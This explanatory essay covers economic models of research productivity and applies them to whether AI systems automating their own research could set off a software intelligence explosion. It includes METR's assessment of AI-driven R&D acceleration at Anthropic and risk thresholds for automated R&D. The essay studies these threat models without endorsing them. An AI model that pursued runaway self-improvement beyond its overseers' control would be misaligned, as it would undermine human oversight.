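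If the number of researchers stops growing, technology never stops improving, but progress slows down. In this example, the growth rate falls from 1.3% to 0.67% after 25 years and to 0.27% after a century. Living standards that once doubled in about 50 years would take centuries to double again.

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times technology doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In the example r is one third, so doubling that total would make technology about 26% better.

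In Jones's model, a one-off increase in research raises growth only temporarily, but how long the effect lasts depends heavily on β. Jones considers an economy whose steady growth rate is 1% and whose growth has just jumped to 2%. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if β is 3, but only after 203 years if β is 0.2.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Defenders of Romer responded to Jones's figures for the whole economy by suggesting that research on each product might be as productive as ever, with the extra researchers spread over a growing number of products. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by studying individual technologies. Their 2017 working paper describes the method and data in detail.

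"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by dividing each technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. Nobody has a reliable count of researchers going back decades, so the paper estimates effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. This measure also adjusts for any decline in researchers' talent, at least if less able researchers earn less.

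Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (growth of 35% a year). They added up the relevant research spending of 41 chip companies and equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold while the pace of improvement stayed the same, so each doubling took 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period. The increase is 8-fold if they count only research that patents suggest was about semiconductors, and 26-fold if they define relevant research more broadly.

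Research effort in the American economy as a whole has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Productivity growth fell somewhat over the same period, so research productivity dropped by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years on average.

Estimates of β differ enormously between fields. The last column of the table applies the formula with λ = 1 to show how much a technology would improve if the total research ever done on it doubled. The table gives a range for crops because Bloom and colleagues measured crop research in two ways.

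| Technology | β | Improvement from doubling all research to date |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 32-fold |
| Sales of listed US companies, over three decades | 1.1 | 88% |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 11% to 21% |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 10% to 17% |

Chips have the lowest β, even though they needed 18 times as many researchers, because the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold in that time. The work became harder very slowly compared with the progress it brought. By contrast, crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year and did not quite double in 40 years, although research on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold.

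What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* collects similar findings from companies in Germany and China. It also describes a study of machine learning up to about 2020, in which progress did not visibly speed up even though the number of researchers grew roughly tenfold. There are exceptions. Cotton and wheat yields grew steadily for long periods without extra research, and β for cotton was below zero on one measure. In Germany's information services, research productivity rose between 1996 and 2015.

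### What counts as one idea

Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that measured research productivity depends heavily on this definition. If one idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, a chip researcher in 2014 was about 64,000 times as productive as one in 1971.

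In the formula, ideas in this second sense get harder to find only when β is above 1. By this stricter test, ideas have become easier to find in chips but harder to find in the economy as a whole, if total factor productivity is a fair measure of innovation.

Guzey and colleagues deny that total factor productivity is a good measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, although the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although the country had not lost technical knowledge. The measure also misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia, which may lower measured productivity by putting encyclopedia publishers out of business.

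These are good reasons to distrust the exact factor of 41. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues concede that ideas have no natural unit, but argue that percentage growth has raised living standards for over a century and is getting harder to achieve. That difficulty is what matters for a growth forecast. Mismeasurement would also have to be extreme to explain the results for individual technologies. According to What's New Under the Sun, corn research would be as productive as ever only if the share of it aimed at raising yields had fallen by 83% to 95%. Romer also came to agree, saying in a 2018 interview that Jones was probably right about diminishing returns.

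### Scarce ideas or wasted ones

In a newer objection, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) agree that growth per researcher has fallen but argue that a lack of ideas is not the cause. Unlike Bloom and colleagues, who relate research directly to growth, they study separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They count patents as ideas and match them to private employers across the United States from 1977 to 2021.

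They find that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research have risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 4.8% more. Patents also predict growth in a firm's sales per worker at least as well as they used to. The part of growth that patents don't explain has fallen, especially since 2002, so something else seems to be holding firms back.

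The explanation in the Asterisk essay, which draws on an earlier version of this work, is that market competition now moves fewer customers from unproductive firms to productive ones. According to the essay, nobody knows why, but market power, regulation or poor financing may be responsible. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, and that a slow-growing workforce produces fewer new companies.

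Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) have another explanation in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They find that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. In theory, firms invest in research until the return just covers the cost, which includes interest, tax and the loss of value as the results go out of date. Since the return has risen while interest rates and the after-tax cost of research have fallen, the economists infer that results now go out of date faster. Their example is VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, which came out in 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals, and lost its market lead to Lotus a few years later. If this is common, research can pay well for a firm but add little to the economy, because much of the firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense, as in creative destruction.

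Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms keep some inventions secret and the standard for granting a patent can change. Fort and colleagues partly address this by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar of research has also increased.

But even if patents were a perfect count of new ideas, these results would not mean that a fixed number of researchers could sustain growth forever. In Romer's model, researchers become more productive in proportion to the stock of ideas, so patents per dollar should rise as fast as the total number of patents. The American patent office issued patent number 4 million in 1976 and number 10 million in 2018, an increase of 150%. According to the Asterisk essay, patents per dollar rose by only about 50%. By a rough calculation, β for patents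 is therefore a little over a half. This is far below 3, but growth would still fade if research effort stopped increasing.

Evidence on whether good ideas go unused would settle the argument. The evidence from chips supports Bloom and colleagues, because manufacturers put each improvement into the products they sold, and the number of researchers still had to rise 18-fold. Crops could provide a better test. If new seeds kept improving in trial plots at a steady rate per researcher while yields on ordinary farms fell behind, the problem would be that farmers were slow to adopt them. For the whole economy, the test is whether growth picks up when productive firms can expand more easily and research stays the same. Both explanations are probably partly true. Mature technologies get harder to improve, and the American economy also seems to be making worse use of what its researchers find.

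### Where new ideas come from

The formula describes how fast ideas get harder to find, but not why. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) gives a reason to expect them to get easier to find. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and a thousand form almost half a million. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* notes that the number of possible ideas therefore grows faster than exponentially.

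Most combinations are useless, though, and somebody has to find the useful ones. Weitzman concluded that a society will eventually have more promising combinations than it can develop. From then on, the limit on growth is the time and money available for testing ideas and making them work.

Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that researchers have to learn what others already know before they can add to it, and that there is more to learn in every generation. They can study longer, which leaves less time for research. A scientist who starts work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career. Researchers can also specialise, but then an invention that draws on several fields needs a team.

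Benjamin Jones found signs of both in patent records. Over time, inventors were older when they got their first patent and worked in larger teams. Fort and colleagues point out that these findings do not directly show that the burden slows the economy. Benjamin Jones uses a model to make that connection.

### Population and technology

For most of history, ideas and population increased together. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains this by assuming that each person is equally likely to invent something useful and that better technology allows the land to feed more people. A larger population then has more ideas, which allow it to grow further, so it should grow faster the bigger it gets. Estimates of world population roughly fit that pattern until the mid-twentieth century.

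Kremer also compared places that had been isolated from one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the landmass of Africa, Europe and Asia. By 1500 that landmass, the largest of the five, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This pattern rests on only five cases, and the places also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

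This feedback between people and ideas broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. As New Things Under the Sun notes, better technology no longer leads to more human inventors, although it could still lead to more machines.

Rich countries have since kept growth going by other means. In Jones's rough accounting, American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950:

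- 0.7 percentage points came from a rising share of people doing research
- 0.5 came from more schooling
- 0.3 came from a growing population
- 0.3 came from better use of talent, mainly as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined
- 0.2 came from a larger share of people having jobs

All of these except population growth must eventually run out, since a country can't have more than 100% of its people in research or keep everyone at school for life. If only population growth remained, incomes would grow by about 0.3% a year. If the population stopped growing too, income growth would tend towards zero. Jones does not think this has to happen soon. China and India have many talented people who never had the chance to do research, and so do richer countries, where few inventors are women.

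### Human limits and limits in the problems

Several of the limits in these theories exist only because researchers are human:

- A new researcher has to be born, and people don't have more children because technology has improved.
- Training takes some 20 years and starts from nothing each time, since nobody can copy one person's knowledge into another person's head.
- Careers end, and much of what a researcher has learned is lost.
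- One person can master only a narrow field, so difficult inventions need teams, whose members spend part of their time explaining things to each other.

Other limits come from the problems and would face any researcher:

- People tend to make the easiest improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for later.
- Most combinations of ideas fail, and it often takes an experiment to find out which.
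- Some experiments can't be hurried, because corn takes a season to grow and a cancer trial has to wait to see how long patients live.
- Physics sets final limits, such as the size of an atom for anyone trying to shrink a transistor.

Duplicated work, which lowers λ, depends partly on how research is organised. Researchers who share their results promptly duplicate less of each other's work than rivals who keep theirs secret.

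The historical estimates of β mix the two kinds of limit. Suppose a kind of invention that took two people in 1970 now takes six, only because each of them knows a smaller part of the field. Bloom and colleagues' method would record a threefold fall in research productivity, just as it would if the problem itself had become three times as hard. Their figures therefore measure how hard progress has become for human researchers, and β could be lower for a researcher who learns faster and can master several fields at once.

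## What changes when AI systems do the research

Several limits on human researchers don't apply to software. A company with an AI system that can do research can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, and each copy starts with all the original's knowledge. Better software also lets the same chips run more copies, so research effort no longer depends on birth rates and schools, and it grows as research improves the technology.

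*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, illustrates the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. But ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about five weeks, and progress keeps getting faster. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling takes less or more than twice as much work as the last.

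### When progress speeds up

The idea production function makes the same comparison, between β (the rising difficulty of finding ideas) and λ (the contribution of extra researchers). Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and research effort R rises in proportion to the level of technology A. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of technology = constant · A^(λ−β)

Any β above zero makes growth fade when a fixed number of people do the research, but when AI systems do it, growth fades only if β is larger than λ. If λ is larger, the returns to research (r = λ/β) are above 1, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a month.

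| β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings in the first year | Unlimited growth on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% less | no limit | after 5.3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less | 23 | after 15 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% more | 8 | never |

Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but how quickly it speeds up also depends on λ. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.2, each doubling would take 11% less time than the one before, instead of 7% less.

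Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below 1. With β at 0.75, software efficiency doubles eight times in the first year, reaching about 250 times its starting level, but only about four more times in the second. A fixed number of human researchers facing the same β would manage about four doublings in the first year, because each doubling would take 68% longer than the one before.

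### Why no real process reaches infinity

With β at 0.3, the doublings take 1 month, 0.81 months, 0.66 months and so on. Infinitely many of these shrinking periods add up to only 5.3 months, at which point the formula predicts infinitely good technology. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Hardly anyone who works with these models expects it to happen, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains what would prevent it.

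The formula assumes that every tiny improvement speeds up research at once. But improvements arrive in rounds, because a new model has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the year's total is also finite, however large those amounts become.

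A singularity therefore needs rounds that shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

The time each round of improvement takes varies widely within AI research. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. Rewriting a model's scaffold, the ordinary software that gives it instructions and tools, can take seconds, but a system that only rewrites its scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord considers it plausible that AI progress would accelerate while the rounds get shorter, settle at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level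 off. The chips, the training data or the general design of the software might set the ceiling, which could be well below any limit on intelligence itself.

This argument rules out infinitely fast progress, but progress could still be dangerously fast. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Estimating r for AI software

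Researchers can estimate r while people still do most of the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought relies most on image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the computing power required for a given result about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI set this against the growing number of researchers in the field and put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were:

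- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints
- 1.6 for how little data AI systems need when they learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems

The estimate for image recognition leaves out techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. It also leaves out new abilities, as opposed to old abilities achieved with less computing power. Eth and Davidson think each omission might justify up to doubling r, which leads them to a best guess of 1 to 4. But companies also bought many more chips over the period, and some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. For a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to 0.5 to 2.

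That range includes both outcomes, and the adjustments behind it are matters of judgement. Most of the data also cover the cost of training a model, but the number of AI systems that can do research depends on the cost of running one. And r can't stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to how much software can improve on a given chip. Eth and Davidson infer that an explosion is more likely if AI automates research soon, while there are still many improvements to find.

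### When people still do part of the work

The threshold of 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones consider partial automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines do some of the work of producing goods and some of the work of finding ideas. Better ideas raise output, part of the output pays for more machines, and the machines help to find more ideas. In one version, growth explodes if

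λ · m / (1 − k) > β

Here m is the percentage by which research effort rises when there are 1% more machines, before any loss to duplicated work, and k is the percentage by which the production of goods rises. If k is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to 1.5% more machines, which is why the formula divides by 1 − k.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, close to the historical figure for the whole American economy. Even if machines did all the research (m = 1), the left-hand side would be only 1.5 and growth would not explode. Growth would explode only if k were above two thirds, which would mean automating much of ordinary production as well. If β were 0.5 instead, any m above one third would be enough to make growth explode.

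In this version, more machines can partly make up for a shortage of people. Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, where the slowest task limits overall progress. If a project has 20 steps that take a day each and AI does 19 of them instantly, the project still takes one day, and no further improvement in AI can shorten it unless AI can also do the last step. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, and it is why Aghion, Jones and Jones stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

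Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies their approach to AI research and finds a less demanding condition for an explosion. People can keep doing some of the tasks forever, as long as the share they do shrinks quickly enough. An explosion then requires fast progress in both efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, so the AI workforce never grows.

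Tadepalli separates quantity from quality because quantity is a perfect substitute for quality in simpler models. Under those models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The computing power that AI needs for a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. This puts r for efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

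To estimate r for capability, Tadepalli uses measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with an estimate of how much research consists of long tasks and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. Only part of the trend comes from better software, but r for capability is still 3.45 after adjusting for that.

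Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are uncertain and come from past AI development. The simulations are more useful for showing how much depends on efficiency, which was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. None of the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of that growth differ about tenfold, so better measurements of the most capable models would resolve more of the uncertainty than any other data.

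The capability estimate relies on the strong assumption that a research task's difficulty for AI depends on its length. Choosing a promising question may take a good scientist only ten minutes, yet it could still be hard for AI. Forethought's paper on generation times similarly argues that an AI system could complete tasks of unlimited length on METR's list and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

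In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model the rest of the economy. Their model has two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, a condition close to Tadepalli's condition on capability. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it isn't evidence about when that will happen.

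### Whether a fixed stock of chips caps progress

AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as to run the AI researchers. To find out whether a change to a training method works, somebody has to train a model with it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the simple model overstates the case for an intelligence explosion if progress depends on experiments that better software does not make much cheaper.

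The outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by doubling the computing power they use per researcher, σ is 1. If they more than double it, σ is above 1 and the two are good substitutes. If they less than double it, σ is below 1 and each is of limited use without the other.

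A hypothetical laboratory starts with one unit of thinking and one unit of computing power, which count equally in the standard formula. AI then multiplies the thinking by 10,000, while the computing power stays the same.

- If σ is 2, research effort rises about 2,550-fold, and it keeps rising as the laboratory adds more thinking.
- If σ is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of thinking can more than double it.
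- If σ is 0.9, research effort also has a ceiling, but the ceiling is 512 times the starting level.

Any σ below 1 therefore caps research effort when chips are fixed. Growth must then eventually fade, unless β is below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. But as the last case shows, the cap can be so high that AI systems change the world before research effort gets near it. If we knew that σ was below 1, we would know what happens in the very long run, but much less about the first few years.

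Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes thinking and computing power strong substitutes.

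They then replace raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even though computing became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

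The data are too weak to choose between the two. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody has published full figures for the computing power these companies used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of large experiments constant over the decade, which is a serious problem for an estimate based on that number. The estimate of 2.58 also has a problem, because if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely.

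The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Forethought gives reasons to think they don't. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers with plenty of time to think could also fix errors before an experiment starts, pick the most informative tests, and stop each one once the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds, need little computing power.

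Better algorithms also let a company run an experiment of a given size with less compute. But Whitfill and Wu note that these algorithms increase the effective scale of the largest models in the same proportion, so the company can't run any more experiments at that scale than before. The compute savings help only if experiments on small models reliably predict how large ones behave.

Training takes time as well as chips. If every new model takes months to train, AI systems doing research have to wait for the next model, however fast they work. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. A 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. Doing this often enough would considerably shorten the time between models, though not to zero.

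### Why the loop may be too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, normally an enthusiast for new technology, argued in a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to automate its own research at some point and to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies. But he thinks a runaway explosion would require a major conceptual breakthrough, since improving AI gets harder at every step. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

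Naam's figure is equivalent to 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where a self-sustaining loop scores 1. Forethought's lowest estimate of r for a fixed stock of chips is 0.5. The two scales may not match exactly, but the gap is too large to be explained by rounding.

Some of the gap may come from λ. In a follow-up essay in October, Naam examines what happens when many AI agents work in parallel. In Eth and Davidson's hypothetical example, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, so λ is 1. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, which means researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

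Naam thinks experiments with groups of agents support much lower values of λ. Doubling the pace of research takes four times as many agents if λ is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. According to Naam, the clearest evidence on larger teams points to gains that are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic gains, going from a thousand agents to a million adds only as much as going from one to a thousand. That can't sustain the loop if every doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

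He also cites figures from OpenAI, where the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused all the extra experiments, each tenfold increase in token use led to about 25% more experiments. But chips limit how many experiments a company can run, however many its agents suggest, so the figures may reflect the shortage of chips more than the value of extra agents. They also don't measure any improvement in the quality of the experiments.

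The experiments with groups of agents are better evidence, but they don't establish the value of λ for research as a whole. When many copies of one model work on the same problem, they tend to have the same ideas and get stuck in the same places, but a research programme contains thousands of separate problems. Naam agrees that more agents can solve many problems faster. His doubts are about problems too hard for any single agent. Large teams of agents should help a great deal if progress in AI consists mostly of small improvements that add up, but they may help very little if it depends on rare insights.

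The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are sceptical because each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. That alone doesn't prevent an explosion. In Eth and Davidson's example, each doubling takes 50% more work than the last, but the AI workforce grows by 100%, so progress accelerates. The loop stops only if the resources required grow faster than the supply. The objection is therefore strongest where progress depends on something that better software can't supply, such as chips, electricity or new data.

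In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also accepts that AI is improving itself but denies that a sudden takeoff will follow. He expects a year or more of rapid progress, partly because AI coding assistants have made the engineering problems of training larger models much easier.

### How far AI research resembles mathematics

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the opposite side in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI advanced much faster than most people expected, and he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

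The comparison bears on the question of rare insights. Mathematics used to be a standard example of work that depends on them, and Naam discusses the most famous case against that view, in which about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize attached. Naam replies that we know only how many agents OpenAI ran, and that somebody still has to measure what the extra ones contributed. This is a fair point about λ, but a weaker reply to the broader claim that AI can now produce original solutions to very hard problems, because the solution exists even if 50 agents would have been enough.

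A computer can check results in AI research, as it can in mathematics. It can verify a proof, or measure whether a new training method gives a better score for the same computing power. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI system can use such checks to produce training data for its successor. The system writes a large supply of mathematical problems, attempts them, and keeps the answers that pass. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

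AI research resembles mathematics less in how much computing power it takes to test an idea. A computer can check most formal proofs with little computing power, so mathematicians can let AI try a million approaches and throw away all but one. Testing a new way to train a large model may take thousands of chips and several weeks. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, mathematics needs a lot of thinking and little computing power for experiments, so its rapid progress doesn't show that thinking can replace experiments in AI research. AI research that is theoretical or can be tested on small models should follow mathematics most closely.

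An AI system can also score high on a test without having general ability. Transformer suggests that companies will need much more data from people and from real use to improve AI in fields where answers are hard to check. An AI system that became excellent at AI research might first make its successors better at code and mathematics, which would help with further AI research, and only later at running a business or judging a legal argument. The loop could therefore be strong within AI research while the systems it produced remained much better at some tasks than others.

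### Whether AI combines ideas as well as people do

The idea production function includes the number of researchers but not what they read. In Martin Weitzman's theory, new ideas come from combinations of old ones, so it matters which old ideas the same person knows. Mi and colleagues (2026) warn that AI summaries could reduce this recombination. A summary gives a paper's main result and omits most of the rest, including measurements or abandoned methods that might have been useful to someone in another field. Scientists who read the whole paper closely may each remember different details, so they may have more varied ideas to combine than scientists who all read the same summary.

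In the formula, such a loss would lower θ, the constant that sets the scale of progress, because each researcher would find fewer new ideas. It could also raise β if the loss got worse as the literature grew and people relied more on summaries. Either effect could be hard to notice because nobody records untried combinations.

AI could relieve the burden of knowledge that forces human researchers to specialise. No person can read every paper in both chemistry and computer science, but a system that did could find connections that specialists miss.

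## How much AI has sped up research so far

AI systems already help to build their successors, so some of the acceleration in the growth models should be visible by now. The most direct evidence, from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, suggests that both have made faster progress since late 2025 or early 2026. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to AI, because there is no otherwise identical company that did the same research without it.

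### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks that METR staff spent inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work.

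METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

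The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

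METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, the lower estimate, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

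Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts still leave the public relying on the judgement of a few people whose future access depends on the company's goodwill.

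There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR considered a large acceleration unlikely in advance, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on compute. It also published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's own reporting. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version, which put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

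### Better methods or more compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and Kaplan thinks outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute went into training them.

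Kaplan's claim affects how much faster research must have become to explain METR's result. Suppose half of past progress came from compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, progress in methods must have become three times as fast. If four fifths of past progress came from methods, progress in methods need only have become 2.25 times as fast.

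Nobody knows how much each input contributes to AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. These gains also include better training data, which a company may buy from people. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final model with little compute because it has already used a great deal on experiments, so falling compute requirements don't show that research could continue at the same pace without more chips.

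### OpenAI's pretraining record

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that was not in their training data. The logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When it reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 over that range.

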